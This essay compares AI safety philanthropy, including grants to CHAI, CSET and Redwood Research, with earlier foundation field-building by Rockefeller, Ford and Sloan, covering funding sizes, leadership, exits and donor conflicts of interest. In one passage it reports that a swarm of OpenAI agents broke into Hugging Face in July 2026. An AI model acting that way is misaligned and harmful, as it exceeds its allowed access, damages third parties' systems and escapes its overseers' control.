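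Its staff recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Fosdick had no such forecast when he wondered whether $160 million of Rockefeller money had made a difference. But the forecast covered only the center's size and reputation, and the center could do well on both without affecting the safety of AI systems.

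In January 2021, some months before its first grant was due to run out, Open Philanthropy renewed it with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. This more than doubled the annual rate. CHAI had few other large donors. By June 2022, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy had given more than $17.1 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund just under $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little more than $120,000. Open Philanthropy had given about 95 percent of the money from these three sources.

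Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes CHAI as part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory and as receiving gifts from independent donors. If the second grant ran for five years from its award date, it ended in January 2026. Berkeley pays its professors whatever happens to the center, but students and visiting researchers depend much more on grants like this one.

### Jason Matheny's center at Georgetown

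In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years to start CSET, ten times CHAI's first grant. Adjusted for inflation, this was about 50% more than Scott's pledge to the Center for Global Development. Georgetown announced the center in *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence services. He had also worked in global health and started a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber planner, a judge who had served on a military appeals court, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst.

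Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) that governments would face more and more decisions about AI and would need good advice. It thought national security officials often confused technological superiority with safety, a point it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. A country that races ahead may also cause accidents or push its rivals into dangerous reactions.

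Open Philanthropy was unusually candid about what might go wrong. It acknowledged that the risks of AI were still speculative, so useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET might provoke regulation too early by drawing attention to the subject. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also emphasized Matheny, recommending CSET to donors mainly because of its organizational strength and especially because of him.

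Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, when Matheny was still in charge. In August it added $38,920,000 over three years. By then Dewey Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, was running the center. The student newspaper, The Hoya, reported a slightly larger sum in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. On either figure, Open Philanthropy had committed more than $100 million in total.

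By that time CSET had published over 120 reports and employed more than 70 student research assistants. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was a validation. The renewal suggests that the center no longer depended on one person. It is weaker evidence that CSET's advice was good, because a funder that has already spent $63 million on a center has reasons to keep it going.

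Toner replaced Murdick in September 2025, at first on an interim basis, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. The center is still active, and in September 2026 it was looking for someone to lead its research on national security uses of AI.

CSET's subjects have moved some way from Open Philanthropy's original argument. Open Philanthropy had wanted officials to think less about winning, but in 2025 CSET held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and its most prominent report that year examined nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts related to AI. But CSET also held a workshop that summer on what might happen if AI systems took over AI research, which was much closer to the funder's concerns, and it planned more work on the most advanced systems in 2026.

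CSET's *Funding Policy* suggests how this came about. CSET's staff choose their research partly by looking for gaps and partly by answering policymakers' questions, and officials who worry about China will ask about it. Ford's area scholars, by contrast, moved toward history and literature because they answered to university departments rather than officials.

### Who pays for CSET now

The 2021 grant was supposed to support CSET through 2025. CSET (2026) thanked 13 donors for gifts made in 2025, and Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was not among them. This does not prove that it has stopped funding the center, since the list omits earlier grants, some of which CSET may still have been spending.

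| Size of gift in 2025 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $1 million or more | Craig Falls, Google.org |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | Eric Schmidt, NobleReach Foundation, Smith Richardson Foundation, Hewlett Foundation |
| $15,000 to $99,999 | Apple, Forterra, Leidos |
| $1,000 to $14,999 | Bockus Brown Family Foundation, Joel Farquhar, NVIDIA, Richard Danzig |

The gifts came to at least $2.4 million, and possibly much more, because the top category has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $14.6 million a year if CSET spread them evenly from 2019 to 2025. To replace them, CSET would need several more donors at the level of Google.org, Google's charitable arm, or one very large donor.

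A grant's length may matter as much as its size. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2024) records a 12-month, $275,000 grant to CSET. The money is useful, but by Moss's reasoning a one-year grant will not persuade many people to leave a secure job.

Some of the newer donors also have an interest in CSET's conclusions. Google develops advanced AI, NVIDIA sells the chips that run it, and CSET's research has informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China. NVIDIA gave less than $15,000, too little to matter to a center of this size. Google.org's gift of at least $1 million could matter, particularly if it became one of a few gifts that the center relied on. CSET says it takes money only from parties that respect its independence. Cornell's peace program worried about similar pressure when it decided not to ask for Koch money, but Harvard accepted it.

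Government has been a minor source of funding for both centers. The National Science Foundation supported a CSET workshop on open science in 2025, and the Defense Department's research agency gave Russell the $280,000 already mentioned.

CSET has also funded technical work at other institutions through its Foundational Research Grants, a program worth several million dollars that Toner ran. It also supported a study at Stanford of how to measure the reliability of machine learning systems. Russell Sage similarly let the economists it had funded choose younger ones to support. Having a policy center fund technical AI research could connect the two kinds of work, but it also added another layer of people between the donor and the research.

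Open Philanthropy has also paid for training outside university centers. It gave the nonprofit AI Safety Support $709,567 so that up to 10 mentors and scholars in MATS, a training program for new AI safety researchers, could continue their work. That is at least $70,900 per person. Scholars can join such a program without a university first creating a post for them, but they still need someone to employ them afterward.

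### The cases side by side

The next table converts each sum to 2025 dollars using consumer prices. For programs that lasted many years, it uses a single year near the middle, so the largest figures are rough. Academic salaries have risen faster than prices, so the older sums paid for more researchers than the converted amounts would today.

| Case | Who chose the subject | Who led | Form of money | Sum in 2025 dollars | Length | Exit | What remained |
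|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, experimental biology | Weaver, with the foundation's president | Weaver | Project grants, fellowships | About $900 million | From 1933 to the 1950s | Government overtook it | Trained people, instruments |
| Ford, area and international studies | Ford's staff and trustees, after Rockefeller and Carnegie | Scholars at each university | Fellowships, center grants, endowed posts | About $2.9 billion | 1950s and 1960s, fellowships longer | Partial; some federal money | Specialists, centers, libraries |
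| Ford, behavioral sciences | Gaither and his advisers | Berelson | Grants to universities and scholars | $290–500 million | 1951–57 | Trustees closed it | A name, survey institutes |
| Ford, center near Stanford (part of the row above) | Berelson and outside scholars | Tyler | Founding grant with endowment | $124 million | 1950s | Endowment | The center |
| Ford, arms control at Harvard | Bundy and Doty | Doty | Program grant, then endowment | $43 million | Grants in 1973 and 1977 | Endowment, other foundations | Center, journal, over 400 fellows |
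| Sloan, cognitive science | Two Sloan vice presidents, advised by Miller | No single leader | Grants to universities | Unknown | Several years from about 1977 | No successor | Degree programs |
| Sloan, theoretical neurobiology | Stevens and Cohen | Scientists at five centers | Mostly postdoctoral posts | $15 million for the first three years | From 1994, with Swartz from 2000 | Handoff to Swartz, now ending | Theorists with university jobs |
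| Sloan and Russell Sage, behavioral economics | Wanner | Kahneman, Tversky, Thaler | Small grants, summer school | $18 million from Russell Sage by 2011 | Since 1984 | Sloan left in 1989; Russell Sage remains | Professors, courses |
| Scott, Center for Global Development | Scott | Birdsall | Flexible five-year pledge | $45 million | From 2001 | Other donors by 2016 | The center |
| Open Philanthropy, CHAI | Open Philanthropy and Russell | Russell | Two five-year grants | $22 million | Since 2016 | Last known grant due to end about January 2026 | Too early to say |
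| Open Philanthropy, CSET | Open Philanthropy and Matheny | Matheny, Murdick, Toner | General support over several years | $125 million | Since 2019 | Money meant to last through 2025 | Center still active, with other donors |

CSET has cost almost exactly as much as Ford's center near Stanford. Ford's money included an endowment and has helped keep that center open for 70 years, while Open Philanthropy's was meant to last about seven. At a 5 percent payout, a $102 million endowment would have given CSET about $5 million a year, roughly a third of what it received. Open Philanthropy in effect bought a larger center for a limited period, which makes sense if the next few years matter most, but the center must find other funders when the money runs out.

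### Who picks the subject and the leader

Outsiders chose or helped to choose the subject in almost every row. Weaver had no training in biology, Gaither was a lawyer, and Wanner was a psychologist who set out to change economics. Open Philanthropy's staff decided in early 2016 to make AI risk a major priority, before they began concrete talks with Russell about a center. Russell was already interested in the subject, as Doty was in arms control before Ford's first grant, so the funders determined the scale and timing more than they determined the idea.

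This pattern is weak evidence of what makes a program succeed, since Ford's unpopular self-studies at five universities also came from outsiders. The pattern recurs because a discipline rarely pays for work that crosses its boundaries or criticizes its direction, and a foundation can.

Like the earlier foundations, AI safety funders have also chosen famous universities. Harvard appears repeatedly in this history, and Berkeley, which now houses CHAI, had received Ford money for both area studies and the behavioral sciences. CSET's home, Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, calls itself the oldest school of international affairs in the United States, a reputation that helps a center seeking access to officials. The Olin Foundation's experience suggests that prestige can also spread a subject, because rival universities copy leading ones. There is little sign of this yet in the history of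 CHAI or CSET, although other universities may have started similar centers for their own reasons.

AI safety philanthropy most closely resembles earlier funders in how it chooses leaders. Open Philanthropy gave several years of funding to one person whom its staff knew and trusted, as Ford did with Doty and Scott did with Birdsall. Open Philanthropy had already concluded that relying heavily on trusted individuals suits a funder that expects a few large successes to make up for many failures. It also saw major advantages in letting others propose projects. Backing a leader fits both preferences, because the funder chooses the person and then leaves most decisions to them.

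The older cases give some support to this method, but they do not show that the first leader must stay. Ford's center near Stanford continued after Tyler's directorship, Harvard's continued after Doty's, and CSET had its third director within seven years of opening. The leader seems to matter most at the beginning, when recruits and donors have little else to judge.

Trust of this kind also keeps the group of people involved small. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing before joining CSET, and later became its director. Danzig's report helped justify the grant, Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about that report, and Danzig gave CSET a small sum in 2025. None of this is improper, and Open Philanthropy disclosed its own links, but the people best placed to praise CSET often helped create it. Accounts of Sloan's neurobiology program have the same problem.

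### Recruits, training and looser resemblances

Weaver recruited chemists and physicists for biology, and Sloan recruited physicists for neuroscience. CHAI's computer scientists instead stayed in their own discipline, keeping their posts and students, and took up a neglected question within it. Thaler's group did the same in economics, and Kahneman's advice to fund economists rather than psychologists could also be used to argue for CHAI.

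CSET drew its staff from government, much as Columbia's Russian Institute had earlier chosen its people as much for wartime intelligence service as for knowledge of Russia. Both centers served policymakers who wanted to understand a rival power. The main difference is that CSET is more open. It publishes its staff's government careers and the names of its donors, while Columbia's dealings with the CIA came to light long afterward in Mosely's papers. Readers can consider this information when they judge CSET's reports, but they cannot see what its researchers say in private briefings.

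Nearly every program that left people working in its field had trained them, including Ford's area studies fellowships and its arms control center at Harvard. CSET's student assistants and CHAI's doctoral students belong to the same tradition. But a student assistant who works on reports for a semester learns much less than a doctoral student who spends two years abroad, so comparing the programs by the number of people they trained would be misleading.

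Endowment is the feature of the older centers that Open Philanthropy copied least. It gave neither AI center a permanent fund, while the arms control centers at Harvard, at Cornell and near Stanford all had one. Its grants resembled Rockefeller's project grants in that it could stop paying, but they resembled general support in how freely the grantee could use the money. CSET could therefore choose its own subjects for several years, but after that it depended on whoever would fund it next.

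CSET's fundraising also only loosely resembles a handoff between funders. Hirsh Cohen found Swartz to fund theoretical neurobiology while Sloan was still supporting it. CSET has raised money from companies, foundations and individuals, set up an advisory board in October 2025, and runs a membership program, the CSET Forum, which is open to companies. These steps could prepare the center to operate without its first funder, but the center is assembling a group of smaller donors itself rather than moving to a successor its funder has lined up.

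## Where the comparison with AI safety fails

AI safety funders choose leaders and universities much as Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan did, but under different conditions. Companies employ many of the researchers, there may be little time, and some of the largest donors own shares in companies whose products worry them. The older foundations faced milder versions of several of these problems, and their experience helps show how much each difference matters.

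### Research inside the companies

American companies spent more on research than foundations did even before the Second World War, but mostly on their own projects, as Kohler notes. Weaver could ignore most of the companies' work or, in nutrition, plan around it. An AI safety funder can't, because the companies build the systems that its grantees study and also employ people to make those systems safe.

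Nobody outside the companies knows how many such people there are. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for figures and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her March 2026 column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

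The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, work that most AI safety funders don't have in mind. It probably also missed people, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the number was too low. Perhaps 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, inside and outside the companies. If both numbers are roughly right, the four companies employ about a third of the field.

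Publications are another possible measure, but they are hard to compare across companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* takes DeepMind's share from an index of papers, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's from what those companies choose to put on their websites, and OpenAI seems to be more selective. Most of the differences it found between the companies were too small to be sure of.

Who controls the research matters more than the exact share. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new safety group, the Superalignment team. Within a year both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, had fallen from about 30 to 16. In October 2026 the blogger thezvi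 reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers and that David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned in protest.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals, but a university could not have removed three tenured professors so quickly. The area specialists Ford funded could criticize American policy in Vietnam and Chile partly because they had tenure. Safety researchers at a company have no such protection, although they can move to a nonprofit or a university.

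Arms control is the closest precedent. Governments built the weapons and kept the secrets, and university scholars studied them from outside, often with the help of former officials. The scholars could still do useful work because much of the relevant physics was public, so Cornell's physicists could calculate why a missile defense would fail without entering a weapons laboratory. It is much harder to predict what an AI system will do without running it, and the most capable systems may not be for sale. According to an Axios report summarized by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted in November 2026 that their companies could safely release their strongest models, and people there were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. A biologist in the 1930s could get a Rockefeller fellowship to use an ultracentrifuge in Uppsala, but an outside researcher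 needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model.

Foundations can still pay for work that companies won't do, or that nobody should trust them to do alone. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked outside organizations to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving had helped start and had given $36 million in November 2025. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that this kind of organization "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He is defending his own grants, but it is hard to see who else would have paid for Redwood.

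Fosdick faced a similar problem in 1928, when American universities had become too rich for Rockefeller's gifts to influence them as a whole, and he responded by concentrating the money. Foundations can therefore still matter despite the AI companies' size, but that size makes it unrealistic to copy Weaver's program, in which one officer could steer much of the research in a subject.

### Short and uncertain deadlines

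The older programs took a long time to produce results. Ford awarded its first area studies fellowships in 1951 and made its large grants for university posts in 1960. Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act eighteen years after Ford's first grant for arms control at Harvard.

Forecasts for advanced AI range from a few years to several decades. In 2024 Fortune reported that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and considered the safety community's fears overblown. The employees in the Axios report had seen systems that outsiders had not, so their alarm deserves some weight, but it was about existing models and isn't a forecast of when AI will match people at most work.

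How much the disagreement matters depends on what a funder pays for. Suppose the funder can either support a student through four years of training or pay an engineer who already understands AI to retrain for six months. The table shows how many years of useful work each person would do before governments and companies make the decisions that matter most.

| Years until the critical decisions | Work by the student | Work by the engineer |
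|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| 20 | 16 years | 19.5 years |

A funder that thinks these three dates equally likely should expect an average of 7.3 years of work from the student, about 70 percent of the 10.5 years it should expect from the engineer. Training the student is still worthwhile if it costs enough less or produces a better researcher, and is useless only if the funder is sure of the shortest date. However, a year of work may be worth more if the decisions come in three years, because so few other people would be ready, and this would favor the engineer.

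Short deadlines therefore count against some of the old methods but not all. Sloan's neurobiology program retrained physicists in a few years, and the army trained language specialists even faster during the war. Institutions can also change quickly when the ideas are already developed. According to a history of bioethics quoted by Muehlhauser, the share of larger American hospitals with an ethics committee rose from 4.3 percent in 1983 to 60 percent by 1985, after a presidential commission published a model law for setting them up. But scholars had been working on medical ethics for more than ten years by then, much of that time with foundation money.

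The possibility that AI systems will do much of the research themselves has no parallel in the earlier cases. An ultracentrifuge could weigh a protein, but a biologist still had to decide which protein to weigh. The first goal of OpenAI's Superalignment team was to build a system that could do safety research about as well as a person. If a company succeeds at this, the number of trained researchers will matter less, and funders will need to think more about who has the computing power and who can check the results. Training people would still be useful, because checking a machine's research would take expertise, but there might be much less time to train them.

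Some donors already plan to move faster. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that the donors would spend 10 percent a year. Rockefeller spent about 6 percent of its assets in 1936. At a 5 percent investment return, a foundation that pays out 10 percent of its assets every year would halve them in about 14 years.

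Benjamin Soskis, a historian who studied the Nunn-Lugar Act for Open Philanthropy, expects donors who made their money in AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. He also thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even if AI donors do, money can arrive faster than a field can use it. Ford would have had this problem if it had endowed posts in Chinese studies in 1950.

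### Could governments take over?

Weaver could stop funding molecular biology because richer public funders had arrived, and after the 1958 act federal money supported area centers that Ford and others had helped to build. National AI institutes are the obvious candidates to take over funding for AI safety. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and other countries followed.

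Berger told Smith that these institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which is one of their weaknesses as successors. The National Institutes of Health had much less of this problem because most of the scientists it supported worked at universities rather than for the government. An AI institute that does its own testing must compete for staff with AI companies, which can pay far more.

Money is another constraint. Britain began with £100 million in 2023, then worth about $125 million, which is close to what Open Philanthropy committed to CHAI and CSET between 2016 and 2021. That is a substantial budget for a testing institute, but it would not go far if the institute also had to support university centers, nonprofits and doctoral students, as the U.S. federal government did for biology after 1945.

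Governments can also change an institute's purpose. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work may not have changed, but both names suggest priorities that could leave out part of what AI safety funders care about. Title VI money, by contrast, served wider purposes than national defense because universities decided how to spend it.

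A public body can direct and fund research as well as run tests. Kohler points out that Walter Fletcher, the secretary of Britain's Medical Research Council, was directing research in the 1930s in much the same way as Weaver. The council later paid for the unit in Cambridge where Perutz and Kendrew worked. A national AI institute could do the same if it had money for outside research and officers free to choose projects.

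A government may take over a well-defined function, such as forecasting outbreaks, without paying for the wider program around it. Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics offers some recent evidence. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How Effective is Effective Altruism?*, its support for the Center for Health Security helped to launch a new forecasting center at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Open Philanthropy also funded a report on technologies to prevent pandemics, and the Biden administration adopted several of the report's recommendations. By 2023, however, Congress had not provided substantial money for them, much as it failed to fund the International Education Act of 1966.

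If governments don't take over the funding, a funder can create its own successor. When Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform in 2021, after more than $130 million in grants, it helped start Just Impact, an independent organization, and gave it $50 million for three and a half years. This was more generous than most exits, but Just Impact still had to find other donors.

AI safety resembles area studies more than molecular biology in its prospects for replacing a departing funder. Public money may well arrive, but it could come with a different purpose and might not last. The founders and employees of the AI companies are now the people most able to replace Coefficient Giving's money.

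### Donors who own part of the industry

Donors to the older foundations also had businesses to protect. The Ford Foundation's wealth came from Ford Motor Company shares that did not give it voting control. The foundation began selling the shares in 1956, and until it finished in 1974 its wealth depended partly on car sales. But what its grantees learned about China or Russia was unlikely to hurt the company.

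The Rockefeller Foundation had a more direct conflict of interest. After the Ludlow massacre, its trustees gave up their plans for economic research and moved to medicine, where the family's business interests mattered less. AI safety funders can't change subject in the same way, because their grants are about the risks of AI.

Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who are speeding up the industry while paying to manage its effects. It names Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as funders of research on whether AI could threaten humanity. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Early in 2025 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved the shares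 into a nonprofit vehicle, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no stake in OpenAI.

Estimates of the Anthropic stake differ widely. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic went public in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 0.8 percent stake would be worth $12 billion, more than the roughly $10 billion that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, held in 2025. If the stake was instead still worth $500 million when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, it would have been worth about $2 billion at the listing, ignoring any new shares the company issued.

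The 1969 tax law limits how much of one company a private foundation and its insiders may own. The limit does little to keep a foundation from depending on a company this valuable, because even a stake of less than 1 percent can be a large part of the foundation's wealth.

Moskovitz says the Anthropic shares bring him and his wife "no personal benefit", which answers the charge that they are enriching themselves. But a nonprofit that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the company does well, so whoever directs its grants still has a reason to want it to succeed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This claim applies less to the money already spent, most of which came from Facebook shares, than to future funding.

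Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at about $38 billion in March 2026, assuming the company would go public at its valuation at the time. At the listing price, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the same price, into a charitable fund. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed everything earlier funders spent on it.

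The resulting conflict of interest is hard to prevent with rules. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review the major companies' safety claims, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the work on that policy. He has also written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer could own no shares and take no money from the company, yet rely on donors whose wealth rises with its stock price.

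Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, goes much further and claims that Moskovitz's shares have compromised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because Coefficient Giving supports it. Protos reported the claim without checking it. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. Bass's theory requires several people to have acted dishonestly, but donors can influence a field without dishonesty by not funding groups whose proposals would cost them a great deal.

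Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She says Coefficient Giving has refused to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving may have had ordinary reasons to decline, and Elmore may be biased because it turned her down. But Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which reported her accusation, so Transformer had no obvious reason to invent it. The best way to judge the accusation would be to compare the proposals Coefficient Giving has rejected with similar ones it accepted.

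The conflict of interest can also favor harsh findings. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a damaging report on OpenAI by a Coefficient Giving grantee might help a company in which the couple's nonprofit owns shares. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face breach may have been fair, but the funder's holdings make it easier for OpenAI's defenders to dismiss such work.

Supporters of neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and smaller government, funded academic work for decades and eventually won. Muehlhauser suspected that this strategy works less well for ideas that don't benefit rich companies and their owners. The environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mostly through many small donors. If he is right, companies and their owners will probably fund safety research that makes AI products more reliable, but not campaigns to stop companies from building them.

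Of the differences considered so far, the donors' holdings are the clearest. But Ford's experience suggests that this difference need not be permanent, because a foundation can sell its shares and invest in something else. Coefficient Giving's donors and the founders of Anthropic could do the same, though many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring after the listing.

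### A field can grow while the danger grows

Cognitive science succeeded, as far as it did, by teaching people and producing research. AI safety also aims to prevent serious harm, and a funder can build a large and respected field without achieving that. Arms control had the same problem. Harvard's center was very successful at field-building, but the superpowers still kept tens of thousands of warheads.

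A funder can be right about a danger without reducing it. Berger told Smith that progress in AI had made Coefficient Giving's early bets "look quite prescient", and that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that the funder picked an important subject early, but it is not evidence that the grants made AI safer, since the predicted kind of failure occurred anyway.

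Even decades without a disaster would reveal little about whether a funder had helped. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a foundation's work cuts this to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding one for 30 years is 74 percent without the foundation and 86 percent with it. Somebody looking back on 30 safe years could not confidently tell whether the foundation had halved the risk, although halving it would be a major achievement.

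Funders therefore have to judge progress by intermediate steps. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, told Inside Philanthropy that his team watched for better ways to reduce infection indoors and for new laws against the misuse of biology, because pandemics are too rare to use as a measure. An AI safety funder could ask whether a company changed how it trained or released a model because of a grantee's work. That would be more informative than counting graduates or papers, but only if the change made a dangerous outcome less likely.

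A funder of AI safety can also make the danger worse. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, when OpenAI was presenting itself as a lab focused on safety. Anthropic's early investors also hoped they were backing a lab focused on safety. Both companies now compete to build the most powerful systems. OpenAI went on to raise far more money from others, so the $30 million probably changed little, but a grant can also add to a young lab's reputation. Ford's arms control money went to universities that did not build missiles, so its grantees could not have added much to the danger.

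This difference separates AI safety from molecular biology, neuroscience and behavioral economics, where the funders mostly wanted better research, but not from arms control.

### The programs nobody remembers

Almost everything known about earlier field-building comes from programs that succeeded, because a successful field has members who write its history and a former funder who wants credit for it. Failed programs often leave only a few files in an archive.

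Historians have recovered the story of Edwin Embree's program in human biology, which Rockefeller closed after the 1928 reorganization. It paid for Raymond Pearl's research on the genetics of mammals and racial hybrids, and for laboratories at Woods Hole in Massachusetts and Pacific Grove in California. The buildings were still used after the program ended, but no field of human biology grew from it. Kohler discusses it mainly to explain what came before Weaver. Yale's Institute of Human Relations and Ford's self-studies at five universities are better known, partly because historians were interested in the projects that followed them.

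The Future Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised grants to nonprofits working on AI and other risks. His company collapsed in 2022, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Some nonprofits lost money they had counted on, and others faced demands to return what they had received. The collapse is recent evidence, from AI safety itself, of what can happen when grantees depend on one volatile fortune.

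Suppose foundations start 50 research centers and 50 fellowship programs, and 10 of the centers and 20 of the programs succeed. Suppose also that historians later describe 80 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures.

| | Centers | Fellowship programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Failed | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Successes described | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Failures described | 4 | 3 | 7 |
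| Real success rate | 20 percent | 40 percent | 30 percent |
| Success rate among described programs | 67 percent | 84 percent | 77 percent |

Only 30 percent of such programs work, but a reader of these histories would conclude that about three-quarters do. Fellowships are twice as likely to succeed as centers, but the reader would think centers were nearly as reliable. Muehlhauser may be too optimistic about the obvious methods for the same reason.

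The histories still contain some information about which method is better. In the example, fellowship programs have two successes for every three failures, and centers have one success for every four failures, so the odds of success are 2.67 times as high for fellowships. Among the programs that historians describe, the odds are 16 to 3 for fellowships and 8 to 4 for centers, so they are again 2.67 times as high for fellowships. The ratio stays the same because historians overlook failed centers and failed fellowships equally often.

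Historians probably record failed fellowship programs less often than failed centers, because a center that closes leaves a name, a director and some angry former staff, while a failed fellowship program is easy to forget. If historians described only one of the 30 failed fellowship programs, the apparent success rate would rise from 84 to 94 percent even though fellowships worked no better. This is a reason for caution about behavioral economics, where a small program looks much cheaper than a center.

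A researcher could correct much of this bias by using a foundation's annual reports, rather than histories, to list every program it began in a given decade, and then finding out what happened to each. Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan all published such reports, so making the list would be much easier than judging which programs succeeded. The bias affects every comparison between AI safety and the older fields, but it is a problem with how people use precedents, not a difference between the two situations.

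### What defenders of the precedents can say

Defenders of the comparison can accept most of these differences and still draw the lesson that foundations were most useful when they paid people to master a subject before officials needed them. Bioethicists were available when courts and commissions took up medical ethics, as the Harvard researchers were when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither group controlled the events that made it useful or needed most of the world's experts to work outside government and industry.

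Berger applied this argument to AI when he told Smith that philanthropy should build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators could later hire the people it had trained. Carter and Perry moved from university centers to the Defense Department in this way. Redwood's investigation is also a fair parallel to the Harvard report, because in both cases a foundation had supported experts before anyone knew which crisis they would be needed for. In Redwood's case, the $36 million grant looked useful within months rather than years.

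On this view, each difference makes the old lesson more important. If companies employ many of the experts, the public needs some who work elsewhere. If time is short, funders should start now. If governments are slow to act, someone has to keep the experts employed until they do. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on copying a particular program or on knowing how often such programs succeed.

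The argument for training experts before a crisis assumes that governments will eventually want their advice and that the experts will still be available. National institutes already struggle to keep staff, and a company can hire away an expert whom a foundation has spent years supporting. The argument also depends on examples in which a crisis arrived and the experts were ready. Nobody keeps a list of groups that prepared for a crisis that never came, or that officials ignored when one did.

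Access is another limit, as it was for the Nunn-Lugar program. Redwood could study the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI asked for its help, and a grant can't require a company to ask next time.
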